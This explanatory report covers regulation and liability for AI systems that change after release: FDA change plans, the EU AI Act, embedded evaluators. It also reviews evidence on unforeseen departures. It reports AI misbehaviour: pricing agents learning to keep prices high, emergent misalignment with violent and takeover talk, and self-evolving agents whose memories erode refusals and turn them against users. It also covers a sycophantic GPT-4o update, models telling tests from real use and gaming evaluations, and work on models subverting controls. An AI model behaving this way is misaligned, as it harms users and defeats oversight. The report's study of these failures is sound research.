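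But the directive requires a defect, and a wrong diagnosis does not prove one, because no doctor or program is always right. A court might accept the old model's errors as the ordinary limits of a useful tool, especially since Article 7(3) provides that a better version does not by itself make an earlier one defective. If it then relied on recital 32 to treat the 150 new errors as harmful unexpected behaviour, the developer would owe €1.5 million for an improvement and nothing if it had left the old model alone. (How developers would respond to such a bill is a separate question.)

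A court could avoid this by judging the new model on its overall safety, as Atienza Navarro's comparison with human performance would allow. The update would then probably not be defective, and the 150 patients would receive nothing, although the old model would have diagnosed them all correctly. Defenders of strict liability can accept that result or propose paying those patients from a compensation fund. Article 8(5) permits such a fund only where no one is liable or the liable companies are insolvent or have ceased to exist. Defenders cannot easily argue that the developer should compensate all 150 patients and also claim that it pays only for defective products.

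## Whether to forbid change, approve it in advance or watch it

Liability rules apply after a system has harmed somebody, but a regulator can act sooner. It can forbid an approved system to change, allow only changes the developer described beforehand, or let the system change and watch the results. Regulators of medical devices have faced this choice for years.

### Freezing the approved version

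On 2 April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published a discussion paper that divided learning systems into "locked" and adaptive ones. A locked algorithm does not change with use, so it always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after release, so the same scan might get a different reading in June than in March. Hogan Lovells (2019), a law firm, reported that the FDA had until then cleared or approved only locked algorithms. Its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, mentioned two of them, according to Zagoudis (2019). IDx-DR looks for eye disease caused by diabetes, and Viz.AI's program looks for signs of stroke in CT scans.

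The developer of a locked device can still retrain it and release a new version. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the developer has to apply to the FDA again.

The main argument for freezing a program is that evidence about it stays valid. If 50 hospitals run the same frozen program, a fault found at one hospital exists at all 50, and an investigator can rerun the exact version that misread a scan. If each copy learned from its own hospital's patients, the copies would soon become 50 different devices, and the tests that the FDA reviewed would not describe any of them. Doctors also learn where a tool tends to go wrong, and that knowledge goes out of date when the tool changes.

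But freezing a model can harm patients by delaying improvements. The hospital's diagnostic model made 500 errors in 10,000 patients where its successor would have made 400. Suppose a fresh approval takes six months and the hospital sees 10,000 patients in that time. The wait leads to 100 more wrong diagnoses than an immediate update would have, even though it spares the 150 patients whom only the new model would have misdiagnosed. Gottlieb was worried about this kind of delay. According to MedTech Dive, he suggested that relying on manufacturers' periodic changes might hold back systems that could learn to help patients sooner.

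A frozen system can also drift, as the ward monitor did when the other vendor's risk scores changed. A rule against altering the monitor would not have prevented this.

### Approving the change before it happens

The FDA's 2019 paper proposed a middle course. With its first application, a developer would submit "pre-specifications" listing the changes it expected to make and an "algorithm change protocol" explaining how it would make them safely. The agency could then conduct a "focused review" of both, according to Mulero (2019) in *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD*. The FDA's paper set no policy, and Covington (2019) noted that the agency acknowledged it might need new powers from Congress to carry out the idea in full.

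In December 2022, Congress allowed developers to change a device without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has already authorised. The agency calls this a predetermined change control plan, shortened here to "change plan". It issued final guidance on plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Ropes & Gray (2024) thought the 2024 guidance especially useful for devices meant to evolve over time.

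A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the hospital's diagnostic model, they might look like this:

| Part | What the developer sets out | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Each specific change, and whether people or software will put it into effect | Engineers retrain the model once a year on recent patients |
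| Method | How the developer will gather data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks | Test on 10,000 held-back cases and release only if accuracy is no lower than before |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together | Fewer errors overall, but some patients may get a wrong answer where the old model was right |

Some changes still need a new application, and the August guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A change that gives the device a new intended use, such as detecting a different disease, cannot go into a plan.

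A plan is attractive because it commits the developer to a test before seeing the result. A company that has spent a year on a new model will be tempted to find reasons to release it, which is harder if the regulator already has the pass mark on file.

But the outcome then depends on the pass mark. The new model in the example passes easily because accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. Suppose the plan also required that the new model get no more than 1% of the old model's correct cases wrong. That allows 95 new errors among 9,500 cases, and the model makes 150, so it fails. The stricter test protects people whom the old model would have diagnosed correctly, but it also blocks an update that would have reduced errors overall. The FDA can ask a developer to consider this choice, but there is no general rule for making it.

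Small losses can also add up. Suppose a plan lets each monthly version find up to half a percentage point fewer cancers than the previous one. After 12 updates, a program that once found 95% of cancers might find only 89%, even though every version passed. The remedy is to compare each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. In its guidance, the FDA asks developers to assess changes against the unmodified device and to consider their cumulative effect.

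A more basic objection is that a plan cannot list a departure nobody expects, though its tests can still cover one. The hospital's developer can write "retrain on recent patients" without knowing which features of a patient's record the retrained network will rely on. If the network passes the tests using a strange method that nobody thought of, the plan has in effect authorised that method. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the held-back cases include the patients for whom the new method fails.

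A plan can include changes that software makes automatically, so it could cover a device that learns continuously. It is unclear whether the FDA had authorised such a device by late 2026. A company that retrains its software once a year and releases a new locked version can use a plan just as well, and has much less to explain to the regulator.

### Watching the results

Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen responded to the FDA's proposal a few months after it appeared, in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*, 2019). They asked whether a regulator that has found a medical AI system safe and effective should authorise only that version or also let the system learn and adapt, which they called the "update problem". They thought the distinction between locked and adaptive systems was a poor basis for regulation, and that regulators should give priority to monitoring risks over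 planning future changes to the algorithm.

Their reasoning starts from changes that nobody anticipates. Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes their warning that subtle updates, which people often fail to notice, or new types of data "can cause large and costly mistakes". New types of data can cause errors in a locked system as easily as in an adaptive one. A program trained on scans from one make of machine may misread scans from another, even if the program hasn't changed since the FDA approved it.

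A change plan has a similar blind spot, because it covers only the changes that the developer intends to make. Monitoring tracks results, so it can reveal problems whose cause nobody predicted. If the share of missed cancers rises, somebody can investigate, whether the cause was an update, a new scanner, an older group of patients or something the system taught itself.

This is a convincing argument for monitoring every system, including a frozen one. It is a less convincing argument for letting systems change freely, because monitoring detects a harmful change only after it has begun, and a missed cancer may not come to light for months. Someone must also have the authority and the duty to switch the system off. For a spam filter, where users notice mistakes within a day and lose little, monitoring may be enough. For a diagnostic program, it makes more sense to approve the method of change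 first and then monitor the results, which is compatible with the case for monitoring. The 2022 law allows the FDA to require that a plan include notification if the device does not work as intended.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) combines advance assessment with monitoring. Its main duties on change apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first group covers systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The second covers systems that are products regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products, if an outside body must assess the product.

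Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. An outside body normally takes part in assessing a medical device. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the European Commission's text of *Article 43* has the developer do the assessment itself. In the United States, the FDA reads a medical device's change plan before authorising the device, whereas in the EU the vendor of a tool that ranks job applicants writes and judges its own plan.

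Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose (product liability law uses a different test). The exception for learned changes that the developer determined in advance applies only if the technical documentation describes them, so it works much like a change plan. The exception does not specify how precise the description has to be. A description such as "the ranking will adapt to applicants' data" would cover almost any change, and a regulator ought to reject it because it does not determine the changes in advance.

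Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose the retailer's tool slightly favours applicants who live near the shop. Managers interview only the top 20 names, so nearly everyone they hire lives nearby, and the records of successful employees then seem to confirm that living nearby matters. The next version favours those applicants more strongly. The duty covers only systems that "continue to learn" after release. It is unclear whether annual retraining by the personnel department counts, although it can produce the same loop.

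After release, Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, the developer must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. That clause might have helped the vendor of the ward monitor by giving it a reason to ask where the risk scores came from and whether they had changed.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and monitor how the system operates "on the basis of the instructions for use". If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk, they must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using it. The weakness is the reliance on instructions, which describe the problems the developer expected, so hospital staff who follow them carefully may still overlook a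 departure.

Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of infrastructure. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches, because device law has its own system for injuries. If the retailer's updated tool had unlawfully discriminated against the applicants it ranked lower, the vendor would at least have to report it. Even a very strange departure from earlier methods does not have to be reported as an incident if it has not yet caused serious harm.

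### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national preparations. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the longer delay.

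The regulation postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 15 and 26 but not Articles 43, 72 or 73. This probably makes little practical difference, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, and until they apply the other three articles have no high-risk systems to govern. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for developers' monitoring plans, which leaves vendors of recruitment tools three months to use them.

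The amended Article 111(2) gives developers a reason to freeze their systems' designs. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from these rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A vendor whose recruitment tool went on sale in 2026 can therefore avoid the high-risk duties by leaving the design alone, even if an improved version would treat applicants more fairly. The vendor could also argue that behaviour the tool learned from data is not a change of design. The rules would then cover a careful redesign but not a departure the system learned by itself, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

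### When an agent changes and its model does not

Rules about modification work best when someone at the developer decides to change something, because that person can ask whether the change needs approval. Nobody decided to change the hospital's scheduling agent, which began putting heart operations last because of a note the agent itself had saved.

If the agent were an American medical device with a change plan, the developer would have had no update to check against the plan. In principle, the AI Act handles this case better. It regulates systems as well as models, so the agent's notes are arguably part of what the developer assessed, and an agent that acts on saved notes arguably continues to learn. If the note affected compliance and the developer had not planned for it, the agent would need a new assessment, but in practice no one would have known to begin one. If an agent saved 40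 notes a day, the question of whether it needed a new assessment would also arise 40 times a day, and most of the notes would be harmless.

An agent that improvises, as the booking agent might when it first encounters a broken payment page, is harder still to oversee, because the system has not changed and there is no modification to assess.

Regulators could adapt each approach to agents. A freeze would have to cover the agent's notes and tools as well as the model, for instance by deleting all notes after each job. The booking agent would then retry the broken payment page for every customer, and it could still improvise. A change plan could describe results instead of components. It might let the scheduling agent reorder routine operations within a day but never postpone a critical patient without a doctor's approval. A careful developer might have adopted that fixed rule anyway. Monitoring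 could track what the agent does, such as the average starting time of each type of operation. A move in heart operations from ten in the morning to four in the afternoon would be obvious, but only if someone had thought to sort the figures by type.

For agents, limits on outcomes look more useful than rules about modification, though they only cover outcomes that someone has thought to list. The 2026 amendments address agents only in a new Annex XIV, which classifies AI technologies so that outside assessment bodies can state which ones they are competent to assess. The annex has a code for systems that learn from their environment, and includes "Agentic AI" in a catch-all code for emerging technologies. This may produce assessors who understand agents, but it gives them no test for when an agent's new behavior counts as a modification.

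### Evaluators inside the company

Approval before sale also comes too late for harm a system does while its developer is still building or testing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot check those procedures.

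Two companies have since given outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

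OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work is narrower and in some cases short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them in training, testing and internal use. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

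Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of the promise. He quotes Apollo's account of one important restriction. If an engineer tells an evaluator, for example, that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

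When a system keeps changing, the length of reviewers' access matters as much as its depth. Reviewers who have six weeks can judge the tests a company uses now, but they will not see what happens when the next model learns to pass those tests in an unexpected way.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison makes both companies' schemes sound stronger than they are, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR and Apollo can only publish and are there because the companies agreed to it. The nearest European equivalent is in the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties. Under that regulation, when a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the system, with exceptions that include medical devices. The Office can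 order the company to provide access and explanations, inspect its premises, make it keep data, and appoint independent experts to help. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

These powers exist to enforce the AI Act, so they are of limited use until more of its duties apply. Evaluators at a developer's office would also miss some departures. They can study how a model behaves in training and inside the company, but the scheduling agent's note about heart operations would be in the hospital's copy of the agent, so the hospital would have to look for it.

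## Can departures be foreseen? Evidence from experiments and deployed systems

Change plans and limits on outcomes protect people only against things that somebody anticipated, and negligence claims also depend on foreseeability. How much people can foresee is partly an empirical question. A developer may know what kind of harm to expect, such as customers paying too much, without knowing the pathway (how the system will come to cause it) or the timing. Courts care most about the kind of harm, but an engineer building a safeguard often needs to know the pathway too.

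The evidence comes from pricing software, language models retrained on narrow material, agents that revise themselves, and an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

Lawyers and competition authorities worried about pricing software well before economists had good evidence that it could harm competition. They feared that rival firms' programs would learn to keep prices high together, even though nobody had instructed them to and they could not communicate. The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke published a warning in 2015, and the US Federal Trade Commission discussed the problem at hearings in November 2018.

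Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with simulated firms. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products. In each period, each firm's program picks one of 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the period before. That makes 225 possible situations with 15 possible prices in each, so the program keeps a table of 3,375 estimates of long-run profit. After each period it revises one of them:

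new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. In the case Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, α was 0.15, so each new result made up 15% of the revised estimate, and δ was 0.95. Computer scientists call this method Q-learning. The program starts by choosing prices at random and experiments less over time.

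Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% is what firms earn under ordinary competition and 100% is what they would earn by acting as a single monopolist. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of many combinations of settings, and the average profit was between 70% and 90%. With four firms, it was still 56%.

There was no general theoretical result on whether two such programs would settle into stable behaviour, let alone at what prices, so the economists had to run them to find out. However, the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had found in 2008 that similar programs restricted output, which raises prices. By 2020, an expert could therefore foresee that such programs might produce high prices, but not which ones would.

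Economists still disagree about how the programs come to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. The researchers interpreted this as punishment, the threat of which also holds human cartels together by removing the reason to cheat. They also found that the profit gain fell to 16% when the programs gave much less weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), as it should if the threat of later punishment keeps prices up.

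Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and confirmed the high prices. Their pairs averaged about 1.78, in a simulated market where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. They also saw the same response to undercutting. But when they forced one program to *raise* its price, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the pairs, which is hard to explain as punishment for undercutting. Epivent and Lambin had reported this response earlier. In 914 pairs, the programs would have returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from any starting point, so their return after an undercut is weak evidence of a punishment strategy.

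They then calculated that the best possible response to each program's fixed strategy would raise profit by 17.5% on average. Cheating would therefore have been profitable, and the programs kept prices high because they had never found the right way to cheat.

The dispute matters for catching the problem in advance. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag those that retaliate against price cuts to keep prices high. Such a test would flag most of these pairs, though perhaps for the wrong reason. It would miss a simpler type of program that Hansen and colleagues studied, which cannot retaliate but still reached high prices.

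In 2020, there was some reason to doubt that these findings applied to ordinary pricing software. With settings at the midpoint of their range, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first, but what a program learns with one rival transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new rivals, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before recovering as the programs adapted. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off and found that 80% of the price increase disappeared. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

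Language models weaken the objection about time because they are already trained and take instructions in ordinary language. Fish and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), studied whether pricing agents built on such models would reach high prices without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes their work as a response to the long training that earlier programs needed and the risk that competitors could exploit those programs. The objection about partners remains. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that experiments usually pair identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms use different models and private instructions, and update them at different times.

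### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compares stations' margins before and after they adopted the software. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, explain its method in an earlier summary.

No public record showed which stations used the software, so the economists inferred it from behaviour. They looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

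Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their profits. A well-run station, for example, might both buy new software and earn more. The economists therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for the individual station's choice, since the brand's headquarters could encourage or subsidise adoption. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

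Better demand prediction alone probably doesn't explain the 15% rise, because it should also have raised margins at stations with no nearby competitor, and Assad and colleagues found no increase there. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with areas where none did, so a margin of 10 cents a litre would become nearly 14. After adoption, stations in these areas were also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The simulated programs reacted to rises and cuts in much the same way, so the simulations may be a poor guide to how the German software works.

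Station owners presumably expected to earn more, since software companies advertised higher profits, and the 15% gain is in line with what those companies claimed elsewhere. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand behaved anticompetitively. The economists also could not see whether neighbouring stations bought the same program, whose supplier might have coordinated them, or different programs that learned separately.

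Drivers therefore seem to have suffered the kind of harm that scholars had warned about two years earlier, though how it happened is still unknown. Showing that the harm was foreseeable would do little to help those drivers in court, because adopting such software without an agreement between competitors would not break competition law in most jurisdictions.

### Narrow training with wide side effects

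Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. To the researchers' surprise, it also began to answer unrelated questions with talk of harming people and taking over the world, although nothing like this appeared in the training examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

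*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training. But a reader of that work would have expected a model that refused fewer dangerous requests, not one that volunteered violent ideas when asked about something else.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing interesting results. The rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%, the better guide to how often an ordinary user would have met the problem.

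Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the effect in GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, then had both versions complete 240 sentences. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they had trusted. A model trained on secure code wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described the speaker confronting the person with a gun. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it consistently when the experiment was repeated. Both had more than 200 billion weights.

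They also found that stopping training early was a fairly simple precaution. In the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, it came late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. Stopping before then kept 93% of the coding skill on average, and the difference in misalignment from the model trained on secure code was not statistically significant, though a small effect could remain.

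Whether a small model is safe depends on its training material. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Chua and colleagues found no misalignment in a 32-billion-weight model trained on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% in the same model trained on medical data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject, eight times each.

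Li and colleagues think the change could have been predicted. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and recorded the internal activity each one produced in a model before fine-tuning. They did the same for the harmful training examples, then measured how far each question lay from the examples' average. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking and 0 no relation.

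That is a strong result, but it is weaker than a forecast. Li and colleagues reported the figure for the layer of the network with the best correlation. Many layers showed the same pattern, but a developer would have to pick one without knowing which would predict best. The method also predicts which questions the model will answer badly only once somebody knows that the training data are harmful. A company that fine-tunes a model on old customer-service records may not know that some of the advice in them was bad.

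Details that look unimportant can change the outcome. When Li and colleagues moved the same content between an advice format and a code format, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways, so a developer who correctly predicts that a model will get worse may still not know what to guard against.

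### Agents that learn from their own successes

In emergent misalignment, a person chose bad training data, but an agent that revises itself can become less safe while doing ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed one of four things: the model's weights, a memory of past tasks, a set of tools, or the workflow that sets the order of steps.

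In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had helped. It was then asked for harmful code, with and without those notes. In the workflow experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds rearranging another agent's steps to improve its scores on programming exercises.

| What changed | Refused harmful requests, before | After | Harmful requests that succeeded, before | After |
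|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The improved workflow produced three answers and picked one, favouring detailed answers. When the request was for harmful code, a more detailed answer did more harm. Nobody reading the workflow would have seen this danger.

In the tool experiment, agents received 25 pairs of similar tasks. In the first task of each pair, an agent might write a small program, for instance to unpack a compressed file. In the second, using that program could be dangerous, for instance because the file was built to overwrite parts of the system. Across eight language models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. GPT-4o was the worst, at 76%.

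Shao and colleagues tested a situation similar to that of the holiday-booking agent that saved a note about a reseller. They wrote 40 short histories in which some action had earned good feedback, then gave each agent a new request for which that action was wrong. In one, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had been well received told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the agents acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the experiment shows how strongly a misleading memory can affect an agent but not how often agents acquire one.

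To study timing, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent after every ten. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund some time after round 50, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. The exact round is unreliable because each check used only ten test questions, but one chance reward was evidently enough to change the agent's behavior. When models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, their safety declined gradually.

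*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a later experiment that found yet another pattern. Agents in a simulated household stored experience from harmless tasks only, but harmful requests began to succeed much more often almost immediately. None of the agents recovered its original level of safety, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. A developer who had read both papers would expect memory to cause safety problems, but would not know whether they would appear on the first day or in the second month.

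Shao and colleagues were looking for harm, so they can't have been as surprised by their results as Betley and colleagues were by theirs. They also cite earlier warnings, including a 2025 paper by DeChant on the risks of giving agents a memory of past events. They believed they were the first to measure the problem systematically.

One of the remedies tested, telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A similar instruction might have made the hospital's scheduling agent a little less likely to follow its own note about heart operations, but it would have been a poor substitute for the fixed rule about critical patients.

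### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Those agents were all in laboratories, but in April 2025 a departure reached the public. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April and began to withdraw it the following Monday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

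The company published an unusually frank account a week later. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the checks before release look like this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off |
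| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

Managers had to decide whether a few testers' unease should outweigh good scores and happy users. They released the update, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

This kind of harm was already known. People at OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Outside researchers knew about it too, and Fish and colleagues' pricing study of April 2024 cites a paper called *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

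It was harder to foresee how the update would cause sycophancy. It combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing each change alone could not reveal this combined effect. Still, a non-expert could guess that a system rewarded for approval may learn to flatter, and OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

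The user trial measured whether people liked the new version, which the developers had trained partly on what people liked. A good result was therefore poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on users' approval or on a list of known problems, but the company discounted their warning.

If the update had injured a user, OpenAI could hardly have argued that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. It would have done better to argue that it took reasonable care, because a vague feeling among some testers is a weak reason to hold back a release. That argument would be harder to make a second time, because OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

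### The kind of harm, the pathway and the timing

| Case | Could people foresee the kind of harm? | The pathway? | The timing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pricing programs | Yes, scholars had warned of it | No, and economists still dispute it | Only by running the programs |
| German petrol stations | Yes, from the same warnings | Unknown, because the software is secret | Partly, since margins in small markets rose only once every station had adopted |
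| Models trained on insecure code | Only in the broad sense that fine-tuning can weaken safety | No in early 2025, partly by 2026 | Yes, by testing at intervals during training |
| Agents that revise themselves | Yes, in general terms | Partly | No, since some changed at once and one after a single event |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, OpenAI had discussed it | Partly | Yes, since any effect would start with the release |

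These cases mostly support Herbosch's view that lawyers exaggerate how unpredictable AI is, since in four of the five somebody had described the kind of harm before it happened. They also explain why engineers find departures difficult even when lawyers do not. For example, a competition authority that expected high prices in 2017 still could not have told a petrol station which line of code to change.

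However, these cases are not a fair sample. Researchers usually test for harms they have already imagined, so published experiments tend to make harm look foreseeable. The only case discovered by accident was also the only one in which the kind of harm was unexpected. There may be similar cases missing from the table because nobody has discovered them.

Testing before release may also be getting less informative. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A test that reveals nothing alarming may therefore tell a developer less than it appears to, which weakens the excuse that the tests were clean, at least if the developer knew of the warning.

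### Foreseeability changes when results are published

Courts judge foreseeability by what people knew or should have known at the time, so a departure that was unforeseeable one year can be foreseeable the next, even if the technology has not changed.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a large model on its archive of medical advice, some of which is dangerously wrong, and the model then starts urging users to harm themselves when they ask about money or relationships. In 2024 the company could have said, with some justification, that the only harm to expect from bad medical data was bad medical advice. By the end of 2026 it can't say that, because researchers have measured the wider effect in several models trained on medical material. They have also shown that stopping the training early often prevents it. The published research makes the harm foreseeable, and the claimant can point to early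 stopping as a precaution the company could have taken.

It is less clear how widely known a result must be. Negligence law applies the standard of a reasonable developer, who may not read every new paper. The European development risk defence applies a stricter standard, the most advanced knowledge accessible. The two could lead to different outcomes when an agent writes itself a tool and causes an accident by using it for something its makers never intended. Shao and colleagues published their experiments on self-made tools in September 2025. By June 2026 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide for people who build agents, was warning that a customer-service agent might write itself a tool for sending bulk email. If the accident happened between those dates, the research paper might be enough to defeat the European defence, while a small developer sued for negligence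 could argue that ordinary practitioners had not yet heard of the problem.

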